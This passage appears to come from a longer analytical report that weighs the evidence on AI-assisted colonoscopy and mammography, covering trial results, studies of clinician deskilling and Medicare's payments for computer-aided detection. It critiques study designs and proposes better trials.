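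The doctors knew which procedures had the software, as they must in this kind of trial, so they could have tried harder in one group. The manufacturer, Medtronic, funded the study. Neither point is enough to dismiss the result, because other trials found similar gains, including those by Repici and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Among more recent trials, however, *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* (2024) reports almost no difference among patients in Europe and Canada, and *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (2026) found only a small one among patients of ten German doctors, each with over ten years' experience.

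| | Patients | ADR without software | ADR with software | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repici and colleagues | 685 | 40.4% | 54.8% | 14.4 (7 to 22) |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,058 | 20.3% | 29.1% | 8.8 (4 to 14) |
| COLO-DETECT | 2,032 | 48.4% | 56.6% | 8.3 (4 to 13) |
| Everyday setting | 497 | 37.7% | 38.4% | 0.7 (−8 to 9) |
| German private practices | 914 | 32.9% | 34.5% | 1.6 (−5 to 8) |

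The intervals are rough calculations from the rates, except for COLO-DETECT's, which the trial reported. The two disappointing trials were too small to contradict the others, since a true gain of about 7 points would fall within all five intervals, though barely.

The benefit of computer-aided detection probably varies. *Effectiveness of the GI Genius Computer-Aided Detection System Versus Standard Colonoscopy* pools seven trials with 9,639 patients and finds that the adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 1.12 times as high with the software (1.03 to 1.22). Results varied more between trials than chance would usually produce. A larger analysis, *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, covers 48 trials with 38,986 patients and puts the ratio for three leading products between 1.15 and 1.26.

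Studies of routine use had mostly found no gain in the adenoma detection rate (ADR), which raised the suspicion that earlier trials had overstated the software's benefit. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, addressed this with a trial in which the US Veterans Health Administration equipped randomly selected facilities with GI Genius and left the others as they were. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that the trial covered over 334,000 colonoscopies, performed by 269 endoscopists at 42 equipped facilities and 547 at 97 control facilities. The ADR rose significantly at the equipped facilities, regardless of the endoscopist's skill.

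This is the best evidence so far that the gain carries over to ordinary practice. Because the facilities were chosen at random, keen early adopters can't explain the gain. The result also includes any procedures in which doctors had the device but left it off.

### Small polyps and advanced adenomas

Most small adenomas never become cancer. Doctors worry much more about advanced adenomas, usually defined as those that are at least 10 mm across or whose tissue looks more abnormal under the microscope. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) counts a patient with one 3 mm adenoma the same as a patient with one 15 mm adenoma.

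Most of the extra adenomas are small. In the trial by Repici and colleagues, endoscopists found adenomas of 5 mm or less in 33.7% of patients with the software and 26.5% without it, and adenomas of 6 to 9 mm in 10.6% and 5.8%. The average polyp in COLO-DETECT measured 5.18 mm with the software and 5.78 mm without it, according to Medicom's *Is AI assisted colonoscopy ready for clinical practice*. The pooled GI Genius trials that reported advanced adenomas, with 6,328 patients, showed no significant gain in detecting them (ratio 1.01, 0.90 to 1.13).

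The usual argument for raising the ADR is that patients of doctors with a high ADR are less likely to die of bowel cancer later. This argument relies on comparisons between doctors, and a doctor who finds many small adenomas is probably careful in general and finds more large ones too. Software that only helps find more small adenomas raises a doctor's ADR without necessarily making the doctor more careful, so patients may not get the same protection.

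The case for computer-aided detection is stronger for sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook and cause a disproportionate share of the cancers found after a clear colonoscopy. GI Genius raised their detection by 27% in the pooled trials (11% to 47%).

Finding more small adenomas also has drawbacks. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) randomised 1,356 people in Taiwan, where the doctors already had high detection rates. Overall ADR with the software was non-inferior. It rose significantly only among people with a positive stool test, and tiny adenomas accounted for the increase. Under American recommendations, patients with these findings would have repeat colonoscopies sooner.

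### Three million records from two eras

Researchers need years of follow-up to find out whether the software prevents cancer. In May 2026, Butt, Karna and colleagues presented an analysis of more than 3 million American colonoscopy records that seems to provide it. HMP Global's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* (2026) reports that 0.21% of patients examined between 2015 and 2019 were diagnosed with bowel cancer 6 to 36 months later, compared with 0.11% of those examined between 2022 and 2025, a 47% reduction.

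GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes a comparison of two periods, the earlier representing practice before AI was common and the later representing the years of adoption. The researchers matched patients on characteristics such as age and sex, but matching can't remove the effects of other changes between the periods, such as changes in equipment, training and the way hospitals record diagnoses.

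The effect is also implausibly large. In early 2025, an American gastroenterologist told The Hospitalist that probably fewer than half of endoscopy centres were using AI. If half the patients in the later period were examined with AI, and nothing else had changed, a 47% fall in the overall rate would require AI to have prevented about 94% of interval cancers in those patients, far more than any trial suggests.

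Shorter follow-up in the later group could explain much of the difference. Patients examined in 2025 had not reached 36 months by the presentation. If colonoscopies were spread evenly over the four years and follow-up ended with 2025, the average patient in the later group was observed for only 56% of the window from 6 to 36 months. Unless the researchers corrected for this, the shorter follow-up would lower the number of recorded cancers by about 44%, even if the real risk were unchanged.

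The recorded adenoma detection rates (ADRs) were 1.8% in the earlier period and 3.6% in the later one, whereas trials find adenomas in a third to a half of patients. The records evidently omit the great majority of adenomas, so the doubling may reflect changes in record-keeping more than changes in colonoscopy. The analysis is very weak evidence that AI halves interval cancers, but it is a reason to run a proper long-term study.

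### Team results and human misses

All these studies measure the combined performance of clinicians and software. That is what matters to patients, and in breast screening the results are now mostly good. As in the reliability model, though, overall performance can improve even while clinicians detect fewer of the lesions that the software misses.

PRAIM is unusual because the software scored every examination, including those that radiologists read without AI. Cancers in examinations tagged as normal are the software's misses, so they can be compared between the two groups. Eisemann and colleagues give the counts, from which these rates follow:

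| Examinations tagged as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to the consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled, per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Biopsied, per 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 45% fewer of these cancers per examination. At the control group's rate they would have found about 36, so about 16 may have gone undetected. Omission errors would produce this pattern. The safety net's 204 cancers outnumber those 16 by more than twelve to one, so radiologists and AI together can detect more cancers even if the radiologists themselves miss more.

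The evidence is suggestive at best. With only 45 cancers, a difference this large is on the border of statistical significance. The counts also lack the weighting that the researchers used for their main results, and different radiologists contributed to the two groups. Some radiologists in the control group may have seen the normal tag in the worklist before switching viewers, which would make the true effect of the tag larger than the table shows.

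Radiologists in the AI group sent just as many of these women to the consensus conference and recalled slightly more of them, which suggests that the tag did not simply make them complacent. They may have been recalling the wrong women, or the AI group may have had fewer visible cancers among its normal examinations. The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert, but this difference doesn't show whether the tag made radiologists less careful, because normal images are quicker to read anyway and the researchers could not time the control group.

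Data on interval cancers would greatly help to show whether radiologists overlooked 16 visible cancers. If they did, many of these cancers should surface within two or three years, and a panel could check whether they were visible on the original images. The data files for *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* already include each examination's AI use, radiologists' assessments and screening outcome, so outside researchers can at least repeat the comparison and adjust for who read the images.

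A randomised trial could answer the question more cleanly by running the software on every examination, hiding its output in half of them, and comparing how many of the cancers it missed the readers found in each half. Such cancers are rare, though. At the rate in PRAIM's control group, a trial would need about 700,000 women to have a good chance of detecting a fall by half in the share that readers find, and more than 3 million to detect a fall by a quarter. The new NHS trial is about large enough to detect a fall by half, if its researchers record what the software would have shown in the comparison group. A cheaper option is to add known cancers that the software misses to the normal workload, as Evans and colleagues did in their study of prevalence.

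If researchers hide the AI's opinion until the readers have finished, as in the Scottish evaluation by de Vries and colleagues, they can identify exactly which cancers the AI added. But they can't tell whether the readers were less careful than they would have been without AI, because all the readers worked under the same arrangement.

A colonoscopy video can't show polyps the camera never reached, so researchers can have a second doctor repeat the examination on the same day and count what the first one missed. If they also ran the software on the first doctor's video, they could divide the missed polyps into those it marked, those that were visible but unmarked, and those the camera never reached. An increase in the last group would mean that doctors were inspecting the bowel less thoroughly with the software on. COLO-DETECT found no significant difference in how long doctors took to withdraw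 the camera, which is mildly reassuring.

Trials that compare the same doctors with and without the software can also overstate its benefit if regular use has weakened the doctors' unaided detection, as a Polish colonoscopy study suggests it might. The doctors would then perform worse without the software than they did before it was introduced.

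## Studies of clinicians' unaided performance after using AI

Clinicians who get used to an aid will sometimes have to work without it, because the system has failed or they have moved to a hospital that doesn't own it. That is when any deskilling would matter. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence on deskilling in only one clinical study, from Poland. At least two other studies, from Japan and Norway, have looked for deskilling in colonoscopy, with more reassuring results.

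### Four Polish endoscopy centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four centres in a larger trial of AI in bowel screening. The centres installed Olympus's ENDO-AID software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on, the software came on automatically on randomly scheduled days and stayed off on the others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before installation with those done on AI-off days in the three months after it. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

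The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. The analysis covered only diagnostic colonoscopies, not routine screening.

| | Before AI | After AI arrived, AI off | After AI arrived, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Adenoma detection rate (ADR) | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

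The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and reason for referral, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89). Healthcare in Europe (2025) quotes a comment, published with the study, that called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

Those intervals are probably too narrow, because the study had 1,443 patients but only 19 doctors, whose results changed by very different amounts. The ADR fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. At their earlier rates, the women would have found adenomas in about 26 more patients and the men in about 13 more, so five doctors account for two thirds of the loss. Calculated from the published counts, the change in ADR also differed between centres, with a fall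 from 39.7% to 27.6% at one and from 21.7% to 20.9% at another.

The two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be regression to the mean. Regression could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it does not explain the average fall well, because nobody chose the four centres for having unusually high rates at the start.

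### Whether the patients changed

The study had no control centres that went without AI over the same months, so its before-and-after comparison includes the effects of anything else that changed that winter. The random schedule doesn't remove those effects, because it only makes AI-on and AI-off days comparable with each other.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. But the extra diagnostic work filled time previously spent on screening, so the doctors' total workload may have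 risen much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies did.

A more serious possibility is that the mix of patients coming for colonoscopies changed. The later period had 587 more patients than the earlier one, about 42% of the later total. If doctors found adenomas in 14% of these extra patients and in 28.4% of the rest, the overall rate would be 22.4% with no change in anyone's skill.

Age and sex can't account for such a difference. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have to fall by about 29 percentage points to lower the ADR by 6. The median age fell only from 62 to 59. The share of men, who have more adenomas, rose from 38% to 45%, which should have increased detection slightly. The reason for referral could matter more, but it was recorded as unknown for 35% of patients before AI and 40% afterwards,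 so adjusting for it can't have removed much of the difference. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also considers remaining differences between the patients a major concern, and notes that the paper gives few details of how they were selected.

Before introducing AI, the four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 colonoscopies. The researchers reported including all eligible procedures, but four separate clinics would be unlikely to come so close to 200 by chance. If the researchers took about 200 from each centre, it matters how they chose them, and the near-doubling in procedures may partly reflect the limit on the earlier sample.

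### Three explanations for one number

The ADR combines a fact about the patients with a fact about the doctor:

ADR = share of patients with an adenoma × share of those patients in whom the doctor finds at least one

Suppose 45% of the patients before AI had an adenoma. An ADR of 28.4% then means that the doctors found an adenoma in 63% of those patients. If 45% of the later patients also had one, the later ADR of 22.4% means that the doctors found an adenoma in only 50% of them. But the ADR would also be 22.4% if the doctors still found adenomas in 63% of the patients who had them and only 35.5% of patients did. If the doctors did miss a larger share, they may have become worse at recognising adenomas, or they may have looked less carefully when the software was off. The ADR alone cannot distinguish between these three explanations.

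Other results in the paper give limited and conflicting evidence on whether the later patients were healthier or the doctors were missing growths. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was 0.062 before and 0.063 after, and the number of cancers went from six to eight. If the later patients had simply been healthier, the doctors should have found fewer of these serious growths too, so the results suggest that the doctors were missing small adenomas.

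On the other hand, doctors who overlook more adenomas should also find fewer in each patient who has several. In a simple model where they miss adenomas at random, a fall in ADR from 28.4% to 22.4% would lower the average number found, among patients with at least one, from 1.91 to about 1.6. The actual average was 1.92, which fits a change in patients better than doctors missing more adenomas, although the confidence interval barely includes the predicted fall.

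The ADR with AI also suggests that something affected every colonoscopy, with or without the software. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same software raised ADR by about 20% in relative terms. That increase would have raised the original unaided rate of 28.4% to about 34%, but the actual rate with AI was 25.3%. Applied to the later unaided rate of 22.4%, it would give about 27%, which is much closer. A change in patients would lower the rate both with and without AI. Lost skill could too, since doctors still rely on their own eyes when the software is on, but then the AI would have left patients no better off than before it was introduced.

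If the doctors did get worse, reduced effort seems a more likely cause than lost skill. The analysis includes 734 colonoscopies with AI, an average of 39 per doctor, though the doctors also used AI in the screening trial. It would be surprising if three months of part-time use damaged an ability they had practised for decades, and Osmani makes a similar objection. Habits could change much faster. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall pointed to a change in behaviour. Their paper suggests that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it.

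The evidence for that mechanism is indirect. The paper cites an experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which people's eyes moved less over colonoscopy video when AI was on. For this to explain the Polish result, the doctors would have had to keep searching more narrowly on days when they knew no boxes would appear. The time they took to withdraw the camera might have shown whether they were inspecting the bowel less thoroughly, but the researchers had no data on it.

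### The letters and the reply

In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more benign interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and focus on something else. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame for polyps and more exposing the whole bowel wall, including its blind spots. In their view, this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is off or wrong.

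If that happened in Poland, something else should have improved. The published results show no clear improvement, but the study measured very little that could have shown one. A patient examined on a day when the AI is off also doesn't benefit from the doctor expecting software to do the scanning.

In the same exchange, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried about sessile serrated lesions, which the Polish study's adenoma detection rate did not include. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed in their reply that any deskilling could be greater for these lesions because they take more effort to detect, and said that trials should test this.

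The reply calls the study hypothesis-generating, which is fair and more modest than much of the coverage. It also describes the fall as following the withdrawal of AI, which is misleading because the centres had not withdrawn the software. A doctor who worked without it one day might have it again the next. The study therefore tests how doctors perform when they alternate between working with and without AI, and can't show whether their performance would recover if AI were permanently removed.

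### Whether exposure distorts the trials

Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that exposure to AI could bias trials in which the same doctors use AI for some patients and not for others. If exposure has lowered the doctors' unaided detection, the control patients get worse care than usual, and the trial overstates the AI's benefit.

The Polish figures illustrate this. A trial run entirely in the later period would have reported an ADR of 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, a gain of 2.9 points. But 25.3% is 3.1 points below the rate before AI was introduced. In their reply, the researchers add that many observational studies have found no benefit from AI in routine use, as we would expect if trials overstated the benefit.

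Zhou objects that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors who treated the control patients in each trial had been using AI. The large American trial in Veterans Health Administration facilities randomised whole facilities. The control facilities did not receive the device from the trial, so switching between working with and without it should not have weakened their doctors' unaided detection. The ADR still rose at the equipped facilities. Contaminated control groups may therefore inflate some results, but they can't be the whole reason that AI does better in trials. Researchers could look for the problem in data from trials they have already run, because a control group's ADR should decline over the first months if its doctors are losing their vigilance.

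### Results from Japan and Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. After exclusions, the researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it.

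The researchers tracked the doctors with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises each time a doctor finds an adenoma and falls each time the doctor doesn't. The steps are sized so that the total stays level if the doctor performs exactly at a target rate. Doctors whose adenoma detection rate had been at least 25% before the AI arrived kept up a higher rate without it, while those who started below 25% showed no significant change.

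An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study comes from a single centre and that the researchers included developers of the software. Over three years, doctors could also have improved for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. A search for a trend after the AI was introduced could also miss a drop in the first few weeks, when the Polish fall would have happened.

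A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI, with more than double the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Distraction might explain some missed adenomas, but it is hard to believe that it made experienced doctors overlook half of all invasive cancers. More probably, the patients in the rooms without AI were sicker despite the matching, so the unaided doctors had more to find.

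In the Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 endoscopists perform a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with GI Genius, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The researchers expected AI to raise detection and the gain to last after the AI was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's quality registry uses this measure instead of the ADR because it needs no laboratory result.

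| | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after removal against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| All | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% | 0.95 (0.82 to 1.11) |

The inexperienced doctors, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, found significantly more polyps while the AI was on. Afterwards their raw detection rate was higher than at the start, but the odds ratio was close to 1. The raw rate rose partly because three of the seven doctors, who had some of the group's lower detection rates, did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase and so contributed less to the average. The odds ratios are adjusted for who did each colonoscopy but not for differences between the patients. In the last phase the inexperienced doctors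 had older patients and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences make polyps more likely to be found, so they could hide a small decline.

The experienced doctors in the Norwegian study are the closest comparison with the Polish study. Their interval runs from 0.76 to 1.12, which is consistent with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The Polish interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89. A fall of about 3 points would fit both studies, so the Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one, but it makes a 6-point loss look less likely to be typical.

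The studies could also both be right, because they measured different things:

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | No novices | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| AI at the time of the unaided work | On some days | In half the rooms | Removed |
| Comparison | Three months before and after | Trend over three years | Before AI and after its removal |
| Lesions counted | Adenomas of any size | Adenomas of any size | Polyps of 5 mm or more |

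Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and fade once the AI is gone. A decline caused by reduced effort would fade in this way, because doctors who know the software isn't coming back have no reason to save their attention for days when they have it. Polyp size could also explain the difference between the Polish and Norwegian results. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing tiny adenomas, as the steady number of advanced ones suggests, the Norwegian measure would not detect the same loss because it ignores polyps under 5 mm. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention, in which case using it would not have weakened their skills.

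### Doctors who train with software

The risk for trainees is that they fail to acquire the skill in the first place because the software does the work for them. They may instead learn faster because it shows them what they missed.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with ENDO-AID to three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each did unaided after training. The AI-trained doctors had a higher adenoma detection rate (35.5% against 30.3%) and found more sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%). The researchers think that having to check frequent alerts taught the trainees to inspect the bowel thoroughly.

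The reported interval for the ADR difference, 2.9 to 7.6 points, makes the result look far more certain than it is. It reflects the 6,000 patients, but only six doctors had the training, and they were not randomly assigned to it. If endoscopists' true rates typically differ from the average by about 5 points, two groups of three who had trained in the same way would still differ by at least the observed difference about one time in five. The result is a reason to doubt that training with AI does great harm, but it supports few conclusions beyond that.

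Small experiments in radiology suggest that most of the benefit of CAD disappears when readers stop using it. In one, eight radiology residents read 150 chest X-rays unaided and then split into two groups of similar ability. One group read 200 more with CAD and found 53% of the abnormalities, while the other read the same images without it and found 43%. When both groups then read a final 150 unaided, the CAD group found 44% and the other group found 46%. Reading 200 images with CAD had neither measurably improved nor worsened the residents' unaided detection.

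Software seems to do better when teachers use it for instruction. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised study in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who practised with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught in person by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, another review, reports that AI-based training helped medical students recognise hip fractures after 100 practice cases but did not clearly help with chest X-rays, for which they had only 15. These studies show that people can learn from software, but not that they will learn while using it in their daily work.

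Some research on trainees uses "deskilling" to mean something other than a decline in unaided performance. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) had eight radiology residents score the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays, and tested for commission errors by checking whether the residents followed the AI when it was badly wrong. The residents resisted the larger errors fairly well, but the experiment did not measure whether using the AI had changed how they read X-rays without it.

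### How worried clinicians are

Many physicians worry that AI may erode clinical skills, but fewer worry about their own. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 American physicians in January and February. Fierce Healthcare reports that 88% had some concern about skill loss and 70% were concerned about current students and residents, but only 28% were concerned about themselves. Among physicians early in their careers, 35% were concerned about themselves.

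Other surveys give very different totals. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses were concerned about deskilling, while a survey that Diagnostic Imaging describes found that only 39% of respondents worried about over-reliance and the resulting loss of skill. Much of the gap may come from the wording. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*, the Wolters Kluwer survey defined deskilling to include a reduced ability to spot the AI's errors, which is a broader worry than working badly without it. None of these percentages is evidence that deskilling happens, because doctors rarely learn of adenomas they missed, and few could tell from experience whether their detection had worsened.

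### A trial that could settle the question

Mori told Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, that more studies need to confirm the effect. The Polish paper calls for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. If deskilling lasts, doctors who start with AI would carry the loss into their second period, and the comparison would understate it.

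A better study would randomly assign doctors either to use AI for a year or never to use it. Both groups would first work unaided for a few months to establish their starting rates. During the year, the researchers would switch the AI off on randomly chosen days and compare the first group's work on those days with that of the doctors who never had it. Both groups would see patients in the same months, so a change like the suspension of Polish screening would affect them alike. Randomly assigning patients within each centre would keep one group from getting the easier cases.

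The researchers could separate skill from effort by regularly testing every doctor on recorded colonoscopies with known polyps. Doctors who know they are being tested will presumably try hard. If the AI group did as well as the other group on the recordings but found fewer adenomas in patients on AI-off days, the likely cause would be reduced effort. If it did worse on both, its doctors would probably have lost some skill. Withdrawal times would help show whether doctors were rushing, and repeating the colonoscopy on the same day in a sample of patients would show what they had missed. At the end, the researchers would remove the AI and follow both groups for several more months to see whether any loss disappeared.

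To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in ADR from 28% to 22%, such a trial would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies per group if all doctors had the same true ADR. If their true rates have a standard deviation of about 6 points and each doctor does 50 of these colonoscopies, the number roughly doubles to 1,600, or a little over 30 doctors per group. Detecting a fall of 3 points, which would fit both the Polish and Norwegian results, would take more than 130 doctors per group. The Veterans trial was larger than that, so a trial of its size could detect such a fall if the organisers also scheduled days with the device switched off.

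## Payment and adoption records

The FDA approved the first CAD product in 1998 after promising experiments on selected sets of mammograms. By the time Fenton's first registry study appeared in 2007, American radiologists were using CAD on about two thirds of the screening mammograms that Medicare paid for. Most clinics bought CAD before anyone had a good measure of its effect in routine screening. Payment records show how quickly clinics adopted it and suggest some of the reasons.

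### The law behind the Medicare fee

Congress created the fee in the Benefits Improvement and Protection Act of 2000 (*HR 5661*). Section 104(d) added $15 to the payment limit for a screening mammogram if the clinic converted the film to a digital image and used software to look for problem areas. The increase applied from 1 April to 31 December 2001. For later years, the act left it to the health secretary to decide whether mammography with new technology should have its own billing code.

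The act's definition of new technology refers to significant changes in the resources a test uses, better performance, and advances expected to improve treatment. The section did not make the $15 depend on evidence that CAD found more cancers or saved lives. Another part of the act directed Medicare to consider clinical experience as well as scientific evidence when deciding what to cover. According to *Medicare, Medicaid and SCHIP Benefits Improvement and Protection Act of 2000*, a summary for the medical device industry, this made clear that coverage need not rest on controlled trials alone.

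Diagnostic Imaging's *Digital mammography payments bill splits vendors and ACR* describes the lobbying that preceded the act, which was mostly about digital mammography. Morgan Nields, the chief executive of Fischer Imaging, said that his company and GE Medical Systems backed higher payments, though GE would not confirm it. The Susan G. Komen foundation, a patient advocacy group, also supported higher payments. The American College of Radiology, the radiologists' professional body, objected to tying payment to technology that nobody had independently shown to be better, even though some of the extra money would have gone to its members. In a letter to Congress, it warned against letting "corporate interests, rather than scientific study" decide what was medically appropriate.

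Medicare's administrator, HCFA, put the increase into effect in April 2001 through *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001). Accounts of CAD's history usually date the payment to 2002, because CAD got separate billing codes that year, which clinics could bill in addition to the mammogram. CMS's *Medicare Intermediary Manual* (2001) set out one code for screening mammograms and another for diagnostic mammograms, which investigate a symptom or a suspicious finding. The code descriptions required computer analysis and a physician's review, but they did not require the radiologist to search the images before looking at the computer's marks, so a clinic could collect the same fee whichever came first.

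| Period | Medicare's payment for CAD on a screening mammogram |
|---|---|
| April to December 2001 | Up to $15 extra |
| 2002 | $17.74 |
| From March 2003 | $19.13 |
| 2015 | About $7 |
| From 2017 | No separate fee |

AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003) gives the 2002 Medicare fee for CAD as $17.14, but the two parts it lists add up to $17.74, which also fits the 7.8% increase it reports. Of the $19.13 paid in 2003, $15.82 was for equipment and other technical costs and $3.31 was for the radiologist's interpretation. Most of the fee therefore went to whoever owned the equipment. The technical part would cover the price of a $150,000 CAD system after about 9,500 Medicare mammograms, and sooner if private insurers paid too.

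### How quickly CAD spread

The main source on Medicare patients is Vijay Rao and colleagues' study of insurance claims, *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010). They counted how often clinics billed for CAD alongside a mammogram. Ridley's *Survey finds widespread acceptance of mammography CAD* describes an earlier version of the analysis, which covered the years up to 2007. Lehman and colleagues give the figures for 2001, 2008 and 2012.

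| Year | Mammograms counted | Share read with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | US screening mammograms | Under 5% |
| 2004 | Medicare screening mammograms | Roughly 39% |
| 2007 | Medicare screening mammograms | Almost 67% |
| 2008 | Medicare screening mammograms | 74% |
| 2012 | Screening mammograms in the registry consortium | 83% |

Ridley's *Study finds rapid growth in mammo CAD utilization* reports that CAD use grew by 91% between 2004 and 2008. The 2004 figure of 39% is an estimate, calculated by dividing the 2008 figure of 74% by 1.91. This assumes that the number of mammograms stayed about the same and that CAD use grew as fast in screening as in diagnostic work. The 2012 figure counts only digital mammograms read with CAD, so including any film mammograms read with CAD would raise it.

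The spread of CAD also made its effects harder to study. Registry researchers need to compare radiologists who use the software with those who don't, but by 2012 fewer than one in five of the consortium's mammograms were read without it. If Medicare had paid for CAD only at randomly chosen clinics for the first few years, it could have measured the effect on missed cancers while many clinics still lacked the software.

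### How much of the spread payment explains

The timing suggests that payment mattered a lot. Clinics could buy CAD for almost three years before Medicare paid extra for it, and few did. Within about three years of the first extra payment, radiologists were using it on perhaps two in five Medicare screening mammograms. But new equipment often spreads slowly at first and then quickly, so use would probably have accelerated somewhat even without the extra payment.

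The move to digital images can't explain much of that early growth. Digital images were more convenient for CAD because the software could analyse them immediately, while clinics had to scan films first. But in 2003, only 5% of the registry consortium's screening mammograms were both digital and read with CAD. If Medicare patients had similar mammograms, most of the CAD use in 2004 must have been on film.

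Later, digital machines probably did more to keep CAD in use. In national surveys, about 91% of digital screening facilities used it in 2008, 90% in 2011 and 92% in 2016. Medicare's fee fell from $19.13 in 2003 to about $7 in 2015, so clinics evidently didn't need a high fee to keep using software they already owned. Private insurers still paid more, though, which may have helped.

Fear of lawsuits may also have led clinics to adopt CAD. American patients often sue over missed breast cancers, and a clinic could present CAD as an extra precaution, although a patient's lawyer could also point to a correct mark that the radiologist dismissed. Clinics had the same reasons to fear lawsuits before 2001, and manufacturers were already marketing CAD then, so neither legal fears nor marketing explains well why use rose sharply when it did. But both could have had more influence once Medicare paid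 for CAD. Sales representatives, for example, could then show clinics how soon the machine would pay for itself.

*Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, a 2021 review, emphasises the shortage of radiologists trained in mammography. It attributes the shortage to low fees and describes the CAD payment as Medicare's response. Section 104 of the act does not mention a shortage, but CAD cost less than paying a second radiologist at Medicare's rate, and clinics did not have to find one. In 2001 Medicare's limit for the radiologist's part of a screening mammogram was 32% of $69.23, or about $22, while CAD cost $15.

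Some of the records suggest that money wasn't the only reason clinics adopted CAD. Medicare had codes for CAD on both screening and diagnostic mammograms, but in 2008 radiologists used it on three quarters of screening mammograms and half of diagnostic ones. They may have found it less useful when they already knew which part of the breast to examine. Private offices, where radiologists more often own the equipment and keep the technical fee, were only slightly more likely than hospitals to use CAD. Hospitals collected fees too, so this comparison is a weak test of the profit motive.

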